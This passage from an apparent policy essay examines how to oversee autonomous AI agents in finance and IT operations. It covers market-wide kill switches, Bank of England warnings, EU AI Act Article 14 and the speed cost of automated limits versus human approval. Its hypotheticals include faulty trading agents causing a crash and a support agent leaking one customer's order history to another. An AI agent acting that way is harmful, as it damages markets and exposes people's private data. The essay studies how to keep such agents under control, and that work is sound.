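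Breeden suggested studying whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that could limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She also asked whether designers could build public policy objectives into trading agents' goals. For example, an agent might accept a smaller profit to avoid selling into a crash. A firm that did this alone would lose money to firms that didn't, so the idea probably needs a rule that applies to every firm.

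A market-wide guardrail for agents would be harder to build than today's circuit breakers, which only need to measure prices and can halt trading before anyone has diagnosed the cause. To stop faulty models without stopping everyone else, an authority would have to know which orders came from agents and recognise that the agents were making a shared mistake. In its July 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, the Bank of England asks whether regulators have the "visibility, indicators, and intervention mechanisms" to contain such behaviour, a question it is working on through Project Logos.

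The July report also advises financial firms to consider AI-enabled defences that work about as fast as AI-driven attacks, and to automate fixes for software flaws where appropriate. The Bank wants firms to control the risks of acting faster, which is easier with automatic limits than with more approvals.

The Bank of England took a more urgent tone in its November report. It described cyber and operational risks as a more prominent threat to financial stability and said that shared AI technologies and suppliers are connecting firms more closely. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank considers the use of agents in systemically important functions still limited, but wants safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority. The Bank also warned that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments even if each agent did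 what its owner intended. A kill switch at one firm wouldn't help much with that, because no single agent would be faulty.

Business Quarter also reports that very few of the British financial firms in the October survey had agents with broad autonomy, but 46% had agents that could act within defined restrictions, and 22% had some with conditional autonomy. Agents with limited authority are thus already common in finance, so the quality of those limits matters a good deal. *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, has called for an AI kill switch before regulation is in place.

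### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, ignore or override its output, and stop it safely. Oversight measures should suit the system's risks and degree of autonomy.

A person who watches an agent and can stop it may satisfy Article 14 without approving each action, provided the oversight is effective. The one exception is the remote identification of people by their faces or other biometric features, where at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

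Most of these operations also fall outside the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes safety components of critical infrastructure such as electricity supply and critical digital infrastructure. An AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud data centre could qualify as high-risk. An agent that rolls back a shop's payment software probably wouldn't, and neither share trading nor retail pricing is on the list. The Act's preamble says that components used only for cybersecurity don't count as safety components. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that most agents are AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk.

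The duties also don't apply yet. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the EU has delayed its high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to the listed uses, including critical infrastructure, and the later one to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Article 14 is therefore not the reason a cloud operator keeps an approval gate today.

### How much speed the limits cost

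Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's oversight provisions ill-suited to agents, which companies build to work largely without people. Their objection has some force because, as Bainbridge argued, a person can follow every detail only if the machine works at a human pace. If nobody has to follow the agent closely, the oversight duty may add little more than a stop button, which people may press too late.

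An agent can keep most of its speed if software enforces the limits. If automatic checks on the agent's permissions and the state of the service added one minute to the recovery in the checkout example, the shop would keep 11 of the 12 minutes it gained by dropping human approval. If it instead ran the five-minute trial on a small share of traffic, it would still keep seven.

The delay added by checks matters more in trading, where the winner of a race is often only five to ten microseconds ahead. A firm whose checks take ten microseconds longer than its rivals' could lose many of the races it now wins. This is a reason to apply the same minimum checks to every firm, as the SEC's rule does, rather than leave them out, because investors lose almost nothing if all firms slow down equally.

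I find the reply convincing for actions whose harm software can measure, such as a position that grows too large or a release that makes payments fail. It is much less convincing when a harmful action looks ordinary. An agent that answers customers during an outage might send one person's order history to another. The message costs nothing, breaks no rate limit and leaves every server healthy. The shop can't take it back. An approver could stop it, but only by noticing that the name on the order didn't match the address.
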